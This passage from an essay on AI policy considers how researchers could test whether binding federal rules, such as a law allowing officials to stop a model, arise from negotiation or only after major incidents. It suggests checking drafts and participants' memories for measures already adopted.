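There is only one Congress, so at the federal level the test has to be a prediction. If Congress passed a law in 2027 that allowed officials to stop a model, after a year with no new incident, that would be strong evidence that learning and negotiation can be enough, though people could still argue that the July incidents had a delayed effect. If several quiet years produced only voluntary measures, and a large incident then produced a binding law within weeks, the view that only a shock works would be much more plausible. Researchers would have to decide beforehand which incidents count as large. Wiblin's example of an attack that interrupts services ordinary people use could mark the lower limit. If such an attack led to no binding measures, waiting for a shock would look like poor advice, though shocks might still be necessary.

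For the measures already adopted, the best evidence is drafts and the participants' memories. The organisers of the staff letter know when they wrote the first version, and the officials behind the accord know whether they were discussing it in June. Researchers could ask them while they still remember.
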